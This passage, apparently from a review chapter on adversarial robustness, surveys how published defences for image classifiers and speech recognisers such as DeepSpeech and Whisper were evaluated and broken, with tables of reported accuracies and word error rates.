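An attacker may not need to know about the defence. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, added random noise of various strengths to the images they wanted to alter, recorded the defended classifier's logits for each noisy image, and trained an ordinary network to reproduce them. They then attacked the ordinary network and tested the resulting images on the defended one. The attack worked with small perturbations against thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10. The attacker takes gradients only from the ordinary network, so it doesn't matter what blocks them in the defended one.

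To use the encoding on DeepSpeech, a researcher must choose whether to encode the audio samples or the MFCCs. Samples are a poor choice. Ten equal levels across the 16-bit range are each about 6,550 values wide, so a recording that peaks at 5,000 would use only the two levels next to zero, and the code would keep only the sign of each sample. More levels would help, but the MFCC calculation takes numbers as input, not codes. Converting the codes back into numbers would reduce the defence to ordinary rounding, and removing the MFCC step would make the recogniser a different system from DeepSpeech.

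Encoding the MFCCs is more practical. Each frame would have 260 zeros and ones instead of 26 numbers, and the first layer would receive 4,940 inputs instead of 494, so the network would need retraining. In *Mel frequency spectral domain defenses against adversarial attacks on speech recognition systems*, Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2023) also defend at the level of features. They add noise to the mel spectrogram, turn it back into audio, and report competitive robustness against white-box attacks.

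But the limit on the attacker applies to the waveform, and the logarithm in the MFCC calculation can turn a quiet change into a large one. In a pause 50 dB below the recording's peak, a perturbation at −31 dB is about 19 dB louder than the recording, with roughly 80 times its power. It could push a coefficient across several levels, whereas a change of 0.031 to a CIFAR-10 image can cross at most one boundary of a ten-level code. The attacker would use the smooth approximation for the encoding and the exact gradient that Carlini and Wagner had already worked out for the MFCCs. Thermometer encoding would therefore probably fail on DeepSpeech for the same reason as on photographs, and that reason has nothing to do with sequences.

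### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treat attack and defence as a game in which the defender should play unpredictably. Their method, SAP, randomly switches off some units in each layer every time the network runs. It can be applied to a network that is already trained.

The method draws r units from a layer, with replacement. The chance of drawing a given unit each time is its share p of the layer's total activation, ignoring signs. A unit survives if it comes up at least once, which has probability

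q = 1 − (1 − p)^r

The method sets all other units to zero and divides each survivor by its own q, so every unit keeps its original value on average. Here is a layer of four units with four draws:

| Activation | Share p | Chance of surviving q | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 2.9 |

Ordinary dropout would switch off all four with the same probability. SAP mostly keeps the strong units, which limits the damage to accuracy.

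The attacker's gradient depends on which units were randomly kept, so it changes from run to run. Dhillon and colleagues let the attacker average the gradient over several runs. They also averaged the network's output over several runs when they tested an iterative attack on CIFAR-10.

| Largest change to a colour value, out of 255 | Ordinary network | SAP, attacked through SAP | SAP, attacked through the ordinary network |
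|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

In the last column, an attacker who ignored SAP did much better than one who took it into account, which is a sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to gradients computed through SAP being noisy and needing a lot of computation. They also tried adding random noise to weights or activations, found that none of these methods helped, and left open why SAP was different. One possible reason is the division by q. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that q can be so close to zero that the gradient explodes, a problem that simple noise would not cause.

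After fixing this instability and averaging each gradient over ten runs, they reported that SAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% with a limit of 0.015 and to 0% with a limit of 0.031.

Those figures turned out to come from a weakened version of SAP. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) explains that Carlini's re-implementation had not averaged the network's answers over several runs. To recover about 83% accuracy on ordinary images, it had to draw twice as many units as the original, which made the pruning much milder. Against the correct version, the attack produced the chosen label less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps.

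Adversarial images made for the ordinary network did better, succeeding 70% of the time. So Dhillon and Carlini ran the network forwards with pruning but computed the gradient as if there were no pruning. This broke SAP, lowering the accuracy to 0.1% at the limit of 0.031. Averaging, the usual way to deal with randomness, had not been enough. They warn that replacing the true gradient with an approximation often weakens an attack, so an attacker should try both.

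In DeepSpeech's ordinary layers, pruning disturbs each frame separately. But the recurrent layer carries its state from one frame to the next, so pruning the state repeatedly could erase its memory, a problem image classifiers don't have. Suppose a unit of the state has a 99% chance of surviving each frame. Its chance of surviving is 82% over 20 frames, but only 13% over all 200 frames of a four-second clip. If it does survive the clip, repeated division by 0.99 has multiplied its value by about 7.5. The division keeps the average right, but the value in a single run is rarely close to that average.

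A researcher could avoid this by pruning only the ordinary layers, or by choosing the units to keep only once per recording. Even then, accuracy on ordinary inputs might fall more than it did on CIFAR-10. When Dhillon and colleagues applied SAP to a network that played six Atari games, its scores without an attack fell by 4.5% to 65.8%.

Averaging the network's answers also becomes harder with CTC. Suppose every run recognises the letter "a" with certainty, but a third of the runs place it in frame 10, a third in frame 11 and a third in frame 12. In each of these frames, the averaged probability is then one third for "a" and two thirds for the blank. Greedy decoding returns nothing, while beam search still returns "a", which has a total probability of 17/27, or 63%. A speech version of SAP could therefore lose ordinary letters under greedy decoding that beam search would keep.

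The attack in the erratum should carry over easily. It needs only the gradient of the undefended network, which attackers of DeepSpeech already have.

### Linear region compression

The poster's fourth defence multiplies a network's weights by a factor greater than 1. Its example is the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is nearly straight around z = 0 and flattens out towards 0 and 1. Larger weights move z further from 0, so more units are on the flat parts, where a small change in the input has little effect.

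With a factor of c, applied to the unit's bias as well, the slope with respect to the original z is

c · σ(cz) · (1 − σ(cz))

At z = 1, the ordinary sigmoid has a slope of 0.731 × 0.269, or 0.197. With c = 5, the slope is 5 × 0.9933 × 0.0067, or 0.033, about a sixth as large. After three layers like this, the gradient would be about 200 times smaller than with the ordinary sigmoid.

However, the defence makes the curve steeper near z = 0, where the slope rises from 0.25 to 1.25. The slope falls only where z is more than about 0.6 away from zero. Larger changes to z also do more damage than before. If an attacker can move z from 1 to −1, the ordinary sigmoid's output falls by 0.46 and the compressed one's by 0.99.

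The most similar published defence is in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017). They trained networks with a penalty that pushed units onto the flat parts of their activation curves, instead of multiplying the weights. They took the idea from biological neurons, many of whose branches behave like switches. Against FGSM on MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.25, their saturated sigmoid network kept 94.4% accuracy, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 81.7% after adversarial training. A convolutional version kept 98.5%.

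Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, rebuilt the sigmoid network and got 96.6% accuracy under the same kind of attack. They found that more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images every entry was zero, so FGSM had not changed those images. This can happen through rounding, because in 32-bit arithmetic σ(z) becomes exactly 1 once z passes about 17, and the computed slope is then exactly 0.

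Brendel and Bethge made the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient, then used the resulting image against the original network. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. With a similar change to the output layer, their attack reduced a saturated ReLU network's accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. They could not be sure that the same attack would work on Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks, because they did not have the code. *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (2021) still presents the idea of saturation as appealing and aims to keep its benefits without relying on zero gradients.

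The poster's version looks even easier to undo, because a white-box attacker knows the weights and can divide them by some factor when computing the gradient.

On DeepSpeech, the effect would differ from layer to layer. The non-recurrent layers use ReLUs that Hannun and colleagues capped at 20. Multiplying z by 5 makes a unit five times as steep if its original z is between 0 and 4, which helps the attacker. Only units with an original z above 4 reach the flat part at the cap. The recurrent layer uses sigmoids in the gates that control its memory. If a gate keeps 90% of a stored value at each frame, 12% is left after 20 frames. Multiplying the gate's input by 5 raises the 90% to 99.998%, so the layer would retain information about earlier sounds that should have faded. The recogniser would probably need retraining to transcribe even ordinary speech.

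Multiplying the output layer's scores by 5 never changes the label of a digit, because the largest score stays the largest, but it can change the transcript of a CTC recogniser. In the two-frame example, where "a" has probability 0.4 and the blank 0.6 in each frame, beam search returns "a". Multiplying the scores by 5 changes these probabilities to 0.12 and 0.88. The empty transcript then has probability 0.78, so beam search returns it. A defence that scales the scores in the last layer could therefore delete letters in DeepSpeech.

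### A transform with no derivative

The fifth defence passes the input through a Weierstrass function. A standard form is

W(x) = cos(πx) + a · cos(bπx) + a² · cos(b²πx) + …

where a is between 0 and 1, b is an odd whole number, and ab is greater than 1 + 3π/2, or about 5.7. The poster does not give values. With a = 0.5 and b = 13, each wave is half as high as the one before and 13 times as fast, so the curve has wiggles at every scale.

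A computer can't add infinitely many waves, and any finite sum has a derivative. This derivative is useless in practice because, with ten waves, it can reach tens of millions and describes the curve only over a distance far smaller than the gap between neighbouring pixel values. But an 8-bit pixel has only 256 possible values, so an attacker can treat the whole defence as a table with 256 entries and look up the result of any change before making it. An audio sample needs 65,536 entries, which is still small.

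The attacker could get a useful gradient by keeping only the first few waves, since the first three account for 87.5% of the total height. This is also BPDA, but it needs a different approximation from the one that works for MP3 compression, because W(x) is not close to x. If this failed, the attacker could train a substitute network, as Hashemi and colleagues did for thermometer encoding.

The transform also magnifies small changes. For these values of a and b, a small change h in x typically changes W(x) by roughly h^0.27. A change of 0.001 becomes about 0.15, on a curve that runs from −2 to 2. The attacker can no longer use the gradient, but a small perturbation now alters the network's input more, and so does random noise.

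MNIST tolerates this transform unusually well. W(0) is 2 and W(1) is −2, so black and white pixels end up as far apart as possible, and a nearly black pixel of 0.02 still gives about 1.4. The transform scrambles only the grey edges of strokes, so a network could probably learn to read such digits almost as well as before. Speech samples take values throughout the range, so a faint hiss would scramble the waveform before the recogniser computed any features. Applying the transform to the MFCCs would magnify the ordinary differences between two recordings of the same word. DeepSpeech would probably transcribe poorly even without an attack, because of the form of its input rather than its output.

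### Networks in a random order

In the sixth row of its plan, the poster proposes training several networks and using them in a random sequence, so that an attacker never knows which one will process the input. The attacker then gets the gradient from one network, while the answer may come from another.

The defence depends on adversarial examples not transferring between the networks, which is the poster's third question. Someone who builds a perturbation against one of five networks may well fail on the other four. But a white-box attacker has all five, and can minimise the average loss

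(L₁(t) + L₂(t) + L₃(t) + L₄(t) + L₅(t)) / 5

If the resulting input makes every network return t, the order doesn't matter. With only five networks, the attacker can compute the average exactly instead of sampling. The perturbation would probably be louder than for a single network, since it has to work on all five.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner beat a related defence that randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs. Its inventors had tested it with perturbations built against a small set of fixed resizing and padding choices, which left 32.8% accuracy, and thought attacking many more would be computationally impossible. The new attack averaged over freshly drawn choices at each step and reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted only if it succeeded on all ten tries.

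A digit passes through a network once, so a defender who uses networks in a random sequence can only switch between images. On speech, the defender could also switch at every frame. With five networks and 200 frames, there would be about 10¹⁴⁰ possible sequences, but the attacker would still only need to make all five networks give the same symbols in the same frames.

Switching within a recording would also break the recogniser. Networks trained separately store different things in their recurrent units, so one can't continue from another's state. The defender would have to run all five throughout and pick one output for each frame. CTC networks may also place the same letter in different frames. Suppose one network puts an "l" in frame 100 and another puts it in frame 102, with blanks everywhere else. If the defender picks one of the two at random in each frame, the output will contain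 both letters 25% of the time, which CTC reads as "ll", and neither 25% of the time, so only half of such letters would come out right. Choosing one network for the whole recording avoids the problem, but gives the defender just five possibilities, as with MNIST.

### Dropout as a detector on DeepSpeech

Jayashankar and colleagues came closest to testing one of these ideas on speech, with the dropout detector in *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*. The detector switches off random units after training, as SAP does, but it gives every unit the same chance of being switched off and does not try to recover the correct transcript.

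Dhillon and colleagues found that dropout did little to protect an image classifier. They suspected that training with dropout teaches a network to give similar answers whichever units are missing. This helps a detector because ordinary recordings should then produce stable transcripts. The results on DeepSpeech fit this explanation. At dropout rates of 0.04 or less, the transcripts of adversarial and ordinary recordings varied about equally, and a difference appeared at 0.05, the rate used in training. Doubling the rate to 0.1 raised the best detection accuracy for Carlini and Wagner's attack from 76.7% to 96.5%.

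Jayashankar and colleagues used 500 Common Voice recordings of about five seconds each, 70% for training the detector and 30% for testing. Every attack had the same target, "okay google unlock phone and delete files". The baseline compares the spread of the frame probabilities with a threshold, while the main version gives a simple classifier four statistics of the transcripts' edit distances.

| Attack | Baseline accuracy | Main version accuracy | Main version AUC |
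|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 83.3% | 96.5% | 0.92 |
| Tuned to survive dropout | 82.5% | 88.5% | 0.95 |
| Tuned to survive noise reduction | 75.5% | 88.5% | 0.93 |
| Hidden by auditory masking | 91.0% | 92.0% | 0.95 |
| Carlini and Wagner, on street noise | 90.4% | 93.9% | 0.94 |

They trained the detector on the attack tuned to survive dropout, except in the last row, where they trained it on street noise. It also caught all the adversarial versions of longer LibriSpeech recordings, but there were only 20.

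The two measures in the first row are not quite consistent. If a test set has equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial recordings, 96.5% accuracy implies an AUC of at least 0.93. A simpler version of the detector has the same accuracy but an AUC of only 0.82. The test set may have been unbalanced, or the two measures may come from different data. Either way, small differences in the table are not very reliable.

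The second row is the adaptive test. The attacker tuned the attacks at a dropout rate of 0.05, because attacks tuned at the detector's own rate of 0.1 almost never produced the target. The 88.5% was therefore measured against an attacker who prepared for a weaker defence than the one in use. The attack also left dropout off in the recurrent layers. Jayashankar and colleagues tried to build recordings that survived both dropout and noise reduction, but the optimisation did not converge in a reasonable time.

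Another possible attack on this detector is to run DeepSpeech forwards with dropout and compute the gradient without it. The equivalent attack on the correct version of SAP reduced its accuracy to 0.1% after averaging had failed.

The attacker may also have set a harder goal than necessary. The loss penalised every run with dropout that didn't produce the target phrase, but the detector only measures how similar the 50 transcripts are to one another, and these vary somewhat even for ordinary recordings. An attacker needs the exact target only once, with dropout off, and the other runs can agree on a slightly wrong phrase.

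*Mitigating closed model adversarial examples with Bayesian neural modeling* describes a later detector that also relies on a network's uncertainty and covers newer recognisers. The attackers in that paper have no access to gradients, so its results don't show how well this kind of detector withstands an attacker with full access to the model.

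## Adversarial training and randomised smoothing on images and speech

Adversarial training, the remaining defence on the Cambridge poster, changes the network's weights but leaves its gradients usable by an attacker. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter formalised a year after the poster, adds random noise to the input, but its guarantee comes from counting how often the classifier gives each answer and holds whether or not the attacker uses gradients. Olivier and Raj name both among the few kinds of defence that have remained effective against later attacks. On speech, adversarial training takes much more computation, and smoothing cannot use the majority vote it depends on.

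### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* puts an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct answer for x, and S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use, for example all those that change no pixel by more than 0.3. Finding the maximum is an untargeted attack, and finding the minimum is ordinary training on the inputs that the attack produces. If the loss is small for every δ in S, no perturbation in S will work as an attack, however the attacker finds it.

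Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the paper approximates it with PGD. For each MNIST digit, PGD starts from a random point within the limit of 0.3 per pixel and takes 40 steps of 0.01 per pixel in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, it returns any pixel that has changed by more than 0.3 to that limit. One ordinary training step on the altered digits then updates the network.

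Adversarial training works only if PGD finds a loss close to the true maximum. To check this, the researchers restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any other gradient-based attack.

An attack that takes less computation may not be good enough for training. When the limit on perturbation size was large, networks trained on FGSM's single-step examples learned to recognise those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD failed on small networks, which gave every digit the same label even though they could learn to classify ordinary digits.

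### What later attacks left of the MNIST result

The trained network classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one run of PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under 20 runs of PGD with 100 steps each.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *MNIST challenge*, invited other researchers to find stronger attacks on a network trained in the same way. They first kept its weights secret, then released them and kept a table of white-box attacks. In November 2017, their own best attack reduced the network's accuracy to 89.62%. The best entry, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%, fooling the network on 162 more digits out of 10,000 after nearly four years. The challenge closed in May 2022. A single new attack reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding by far more.

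The result holds only for the set S used in training, since changing a few pixels by large amounts still fools such networks. Even within S, 88.00% is only an upper limit on accuracy, because someone may find a better attack. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, 2019) gives a lower limit for a different network, trained so that its worst case is easy to bound. At most 8.05% of digits can be misread under any perturbation of up to 0.3 per pixel, so its accuracy is at least 91.95%. This network is therefore provably more robust at this perturbation size than the one in the challenge.

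Progress on photographs took longer. The CIFAR-10 network in the 2017 paper kept 45.8% accuracy under attack, while the best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 73.71% and scores 93.68% on ordinary images. Its training used an additional 300 million synthetic images. The entry below it adds an operation to the same network and seemed to reach 75.28%, until an attack using BPDA reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

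### The cost of one training example on speech

Ordinary training runs the network forwards and backwards once per example. Adversarial training with k attack steps does this k + 1 times, or 41 times for the MNIST network and 8 times for the CIFAR-10 network. On a four-second speech clip, each run must also process 200 frames in order through the recurrent layer, then go back through them in reverse.

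Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech took up to 5,000 steps and about an hour per recording. A hundred hours of speech would make 90,000 four-second clips, so attacking each clip once at that speed would take about ten years on one graphics card. Processing ten clips together could plausibly cut the time to five minutes per clip, or about ten months in total. Both estimates cover a single pass through the data, and training normally takes several.

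Adversarial training does not need that attack, though, because it only needs a perturbation within a fixed limit that raises the loss of the correct transcript. Carlini and Wagner sought the quietest perturbation that produces one exact phrase. Training against the simpler kind of perturbation also covers targeted attacks, because a recogniser that returns the correct transcript for every δ in S can't return the attacker's phrase. The untargeted PGD attack that Olivier and Raj ran on speech takes 50 steps. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, another 50-step attack took about ten seconds per recording on one graphics card, including the time to generate the audio with a vocoder. At that speed, attacking 90,000 recordings would take about ten days.

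The amount of computation required may explain why early work on speech used simpler methods. Olivier and Raj mention a recogniser trained on FGSM examples in 2018, an approach they consider much less robust than training with PGD. In the MNIST experiments, FGSM training also gave less robustness than PGD training, at least for large perturbation limits.

### Adversarially trained recognisers in 2026

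*Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares four versions of adversarial training on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-small. The table gives the word error rate (WER) on 999 LibriSpeech recordings. MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are iterative attacks that smooth the gradient to make their perturbations transfer better to other models. The feature attack changes an internal representation of the speech, which a vocoder then turns back into audio.

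| Attack | Undefended | Four adversarially trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.70–5.86% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.13–9.80% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.65% | 16.20–16.98% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84% | 30.29–39.14% |
| Feature attack | 75.43% | 67.23–71.26% |

Adversarial training cost about one percentage point on ordinary speech and seems to have almost eliminated the damage from PGD. But the attackers computed every perturbation on the undefended Whisper-small and then played the result to the defended versions. This is a much weaker test than a white-box attack. The 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10 give an idea of how much weaker:

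| Network on which the attacker ran PGD | Accuracy of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| A copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |
| A separate adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| The network itself | 45.8% |

Perturbations generated on the ordinary copy barely reduced the network's accuracy, but a direct attack cut it by nearly half. The speech recogniser could have a similar weakness despite its WER of 8% to 10%. VMI-FGSM, an attack that transfers better, pushed the WER above 30%, which suggests that it does.

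The feature attack succeeds for another reason. Adversarial training trains a recogniser on waveform perturbations of limited size, but a vocoder can change the waveform a lot without changing what people hear. Volunteers who transcribed the altered recordings had a WER of only 5.47%. The MNIST network was vulnerable in the same way when an attacker changed a few pixels completely, so this failure doesn't require a speech-specific explanation.

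Results on Mandarin were similar. Under PGD, the character error rate fell from 69.01% to about 15%, but under the feature attack it fell only from 72.25% to about 66%.

*TransferBreaker* also concentrates on transferred attacks, in its case from a public base model to recognisers fine-tuned from it. When its defence was used during fine-tuning, the strongest of its own attacks, at an SNR of 27 dB, produced a WER of 17.2% to 32.7% on Polish and Portuguese, depending on the recogniser. This result is relevant to anyone who fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new weights private, but it gives little evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who has those weights.

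### Counting noisy copies of a digit

Randomised smoothing starts with an ordinary classifier f and builds a new one, g, by a vote. It makes many copies of the input, adds separate Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label k with the largest P(f(x + noise) = k)

Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a digit as 7. An attacker adds δ to the digit, which shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "7" on one side and every other label on the other. Since 90% of the copies lie on the "7" side, the centre of the cloud is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. To change the majority label, the attacker has to move the centre across the boundary, which takes a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.32 when σ = 0.25. A perturbation of length 0.2 moves the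 cloud by 0.8 standard deviations, and f still labels 68% of the copies as 7.

With several labels, the general formula for the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. No perturbation shorter than R can change the answer of g. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker finds δ, so gradient masking can't inflate R.

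In practice the defender has to estimate p₁ from a finite number of copies. If the model classifies all 1,000 copies as 7, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. If 10,000 copies all agree, the radius is 0.80. Running the model on this many copies is practical for a small digit classifier, but much less so for a speech recogniser.

More noise gives a larger certified radius only if the model can still classify the noisy input correctly. Olivier and Raj describe smoothing as replacing the problem of adversarial perturbations with that of white noise, which developers can tackle by training on noisy data.

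### Why whole sentences cannot win a vote

At the noise levels that Olivier and Raj used, DeepSpeech 2 made so many word errors that it transcribed nearly every noisy copy differently. At σ = 0.01 its word error rate was 27%, so it got a word right about 73% of the time. If errors were independent, it would get every word of a 20-word sentence right in only 0.2% of copies. A hundred copies would probably not include the correct transcript, but the correct word would still have a clear majority at each position.

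Majority voting fails on full transcripts because a speech recogniser can return a different sentence for each noisy copy of a recording. A digit classifier has only ten possible labels, so at least one label must receive ten or more of 100 votes. A recogniser of single spoken words could use majority voting unchanged.

Olivier and Raj tried two ways to improve the individual transcripts. They continued training DeepSpeech 2 on noisy recordings for a single pass through the data. They also tried speech enhancement, which needs no retraining. After adding the noise, they applied a filter that estimates how strong the speech is relative to the noise at each frequency and turns down the frequencies where noise dominates. The filter worked better than a neural enhancement system, probably because that system had learned to remove everyday background noise, not Gaussian noise.

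They also compared ways of combining the transcripts. The table shows the WER on LibriSpeech with noise but no attack. Without noise, the WER was 9.7%.

| DeepSpeech 2 with | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| Majority vote over 100 copies | 27% | 69% |
| Average of the frame scores of 100 copies | 25% | 62% |
| Word-level vote (ROVER) over 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
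| Enhancement, one copy | 17% | 33% |
| Enhancement and ROVER | 14% | 26% |
| Training on noise, one copy | 11% | 16% |
| Training on noise and ROVER | 9% | 12% |

Under attack, averaging the frame scores could also let a few badly affected copies outweigh all the others, because an adversarial recording can produce extremely high scores. Voting avoids this because each copy counts once.

### A three-transcript vote

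The US standards institute NIST introduced ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction) in 1997 to combine the transcripts of different recognisers. Olivier and Raj use it on transcripts from the same recogniser. ROVER takes the first transcript as a base and aligns the others to it one at a time, using each word's timing and the edits that define the word error rate. It then picks the most frequent word in each position.

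Dong, Yan and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system*, print several of DeepSpeech's transcripts of noisy copies of one sentence, "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". Copies 1 and 2 below come from the ordinary recording. Copy 3 comes from an adversarial version, which DeepSpeech had transcribed as "this is an adversarial example" before they added noise.

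| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | she | he | she |
| had | had | had | had |
| yedark | redark | redark | redark |
| sutin | sutin | suvin | sutin |
| greacy | greacy | greacy | greacy |
| wash | watch | watch | watch |
| water | water | water | water |
| all | all | all | all |
| year | yer | year | year |

A vote on whole sentences would end in a three-way tie. The word-level vote returns "she had redark sutin greacy watch water all year", which matches none of the three copies. It has six errors when compared with the eleven-word original sentence, while the copies have five, seven and seven. The vote removes "he" and "yer", which occur in one copy each, but keeps "watch", which two copies share.

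Positions can also be empty. DeepSpeech's transcript of the ordinary recording without noise has "her dark" where the transcripts of the noisy copies have one word. If that transcript were included in the vote, ROVER would need an extra position, and the one-word transcripts would count as votes for no word there.

Voting can't correct errors that most copies share. If each of 16 copies got a word wrong 27% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote would leave about 4% of the words wrong, but ROVER left 20%. DeepSpeech 2 evidently got many of the same words wrong in most copies. Using 32 copies instead of 16 didn't change the rounded WER, and ROVER's running time grew faster than the number of copies.

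### Results under attack

Olivier and Raj attacked the first 100 recordings of LibriSpeech's test set. To compute the gradient, they treated the enhancement filter as if it changed nothing and averaged over 16 noisy runs. On a version trained with σ = 0.02, an attack at 30 dB SNR raised the WER to 46% with averaging, compared with 39% without it.

| DeepSpeech 2 | WER, no attack | WER, PGD at 30 dB | WER, PGD at 20 dB | SNR needed for a chosen phrase |
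|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 89% | 100% | 27 dB |
| Noise only in training, σ = 0.01 | 12% | 64% | 100% | 19 dB |
| Noise in training and use, σ = 0.01 | 11% | 46% | 82% | 14 dB |
| The same with ROVER | 9% | 43% | 81% | 14 dB |
| Noise in training and use, σ = 0.02 | 19% | 46% | 77% | 8 dB |
| The same with ROVER | 14% | 46% | 77% | 8 dB |

The defence works much better against targeted attacks than against untargeted ones. At σ = 0.02, an attacker needs a perturbation nine times as large as on the undefended recogniser to produce a chosen phrase, and listeners can easily hear it. But a fairly quiet perturbation, at 30 dB, can still make the recogniser get more than 40% of the words wrong if the attacker only wants to spoil the transcript.

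Almost all of the robustness comes from the noise and from training on it. ROVER hardly changes the results under attack, but it lowers the WER on ordinary speech from 19% to 14% at σ = 0.02, so a defender can use more noise.

The targeted results also depend on only three target sentences. For each recording, the attack used the one closest in length to the transcript, so the results are weaker evidence about other phrases than Carlini and Wagner's, which used random targets.

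Olivier and Raj also defended a Transformer, a newer type of recogniser, with enhancement and ROVER but no retraining. Without an attack, its WER was 5.7% undefended, 8.1% at σ = 0.01 and 15% at σ = 0.02. They ran only untargeted attacks on it because they knew of no available targeted attack for this type of recogniser. For attacks at 20 dB or quieter, they report that their defended models had WERs 20 to 50 points lower than undefended DeepSpeech 2. For the Transformer, part of that difference may come from its being a better recogniser than DeepSpeech 2, not from the defence.

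On speech, randomised smoothing has only a weak guarantee in theory and none in practice. Olivier and Raj's certificate, which keeps the transcript within a chosen WER of some sentence, takes too many runs to compute. It also applies to single noisy runs, not to the sentence that ROVER assembles from them. On a four-second clip with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, even a perturbation at 35 dB, the quietest they tested, is about ten times as large as the certified radius of 0.023. Like the 88.00% on MNIST, the figures in the table are therefore measurements against particular attacks, and a better attack could worsen them.

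### Noise in the mel spectrogram

Mehlman and Sreeram object that many defences for speech simply adapt image methods and ignore how speech is structured in time and frequency. They name randomised smoothing as an example, since it adds the same kind of noise to a waveform as to a photograph. Their alternative, mel-domain noise flooding, has four steps:

1. Convert the recording into a mel spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency band in each frame.
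2. Add Gaussian noise to the spectrogram.
3. Turn the result back into audio with a neural vocoder, either MelGAN or WaveGAN.
4. Transcribe that audio with a version of DeepSpeech 2 fine-tuned on such recordings.

The conversion discards detail that speech does not need, and they hope it also discards much of the perturbation. Their approach still has some connection to image methods. They took the term "noise flooding" from *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajaratnam and Kalita, 2018), which measured how much noise it takes to change a classifier's output for a one-word command. Rajaratnam and Kalita had adapted the idea from a defence for images.

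The table gives the WER under untargeted PGD. Each attack is limited in either the Euclidean length of the perturbation or the change to any one sample. The WaveGAN results come from 100 recordings and the rest from 500.

| Defence | No attack | Length up to 0.5 | Length up to 1.5 | Each sample up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 57.1% | 87.9% | 115.4% |
| Randomised smoothing | 15.7% | 30.0% | 70.6% | 93.3% |
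| MelGAN alone | 14.8% | 63.0% | 84.2% | 104.0% |
| MelGAN with noise | 16.0% | 31.0% | 52.4% | 65.6% |
| WaveGAN alone | 17.6% | 26.2% | 39.2% | 41.7% |

With MelGAN, nearly all the benefit comes from the noise. The MelGAN version clearly beats smoothing against large perturbations and does about as well against small ones. But the smoothing in this comparison averages character probabilities over five copies, and Olivier and Raj had found averaging much less effective than ROVER. Mehlman and Sreeram also describe fine-tuning the recogniser for their own defence but not for smoothing, even though training on noise makes a large difference to smoothing.

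An adaptive attack that averaged the gradient over five runs raised the WER of MelGAN with noise from 52.4% to 63.3% at the length limit of 1.5. This removed more than half of its lead over smoothing, although smoothing might also do worse against such an attack. The paper reports no such test for WaveGAN, which has the best figures in the table. WaveGAN takes a fresh random input each run, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the attacker's gradients vary, so gradient masking could account for part of its advantage.

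Mehlman and Sreeram also shaped the noise to match the attack. They measured which frequencies the perturbations used in 100 adversarial recordings, found mostly low ones, and put more noise there. Shaping lowered the WER from 64.0% to 52.4% against the kind of attack they had measured, but raised it from 25.8% to 65.6% against the attack limited to 0.01 per sample. An attacker who knows the shape of the noise could also move the perturbation to the frequencies that receive the least noise, but they did not test this.

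## Input cleaning and the temporal-dependency test on speech

Yang and colleagues asked whether lessons from adversarial images apply to audio, five years before Mehlman and Sreeram objected that speech defences borrow too much from images. They tested four ways of cleaning a recording before recognition, all adapted from work on images, and proposed a detector that relies on how speech unfolds in time. They concluded that cleaning fails on speech much as it does on images, while a defence that uses a special property of audio can succeed. Later work mostly supports their conclusion about cleaning, but a better attack defeated their detector in 2020.

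### Four ways to clean a recording

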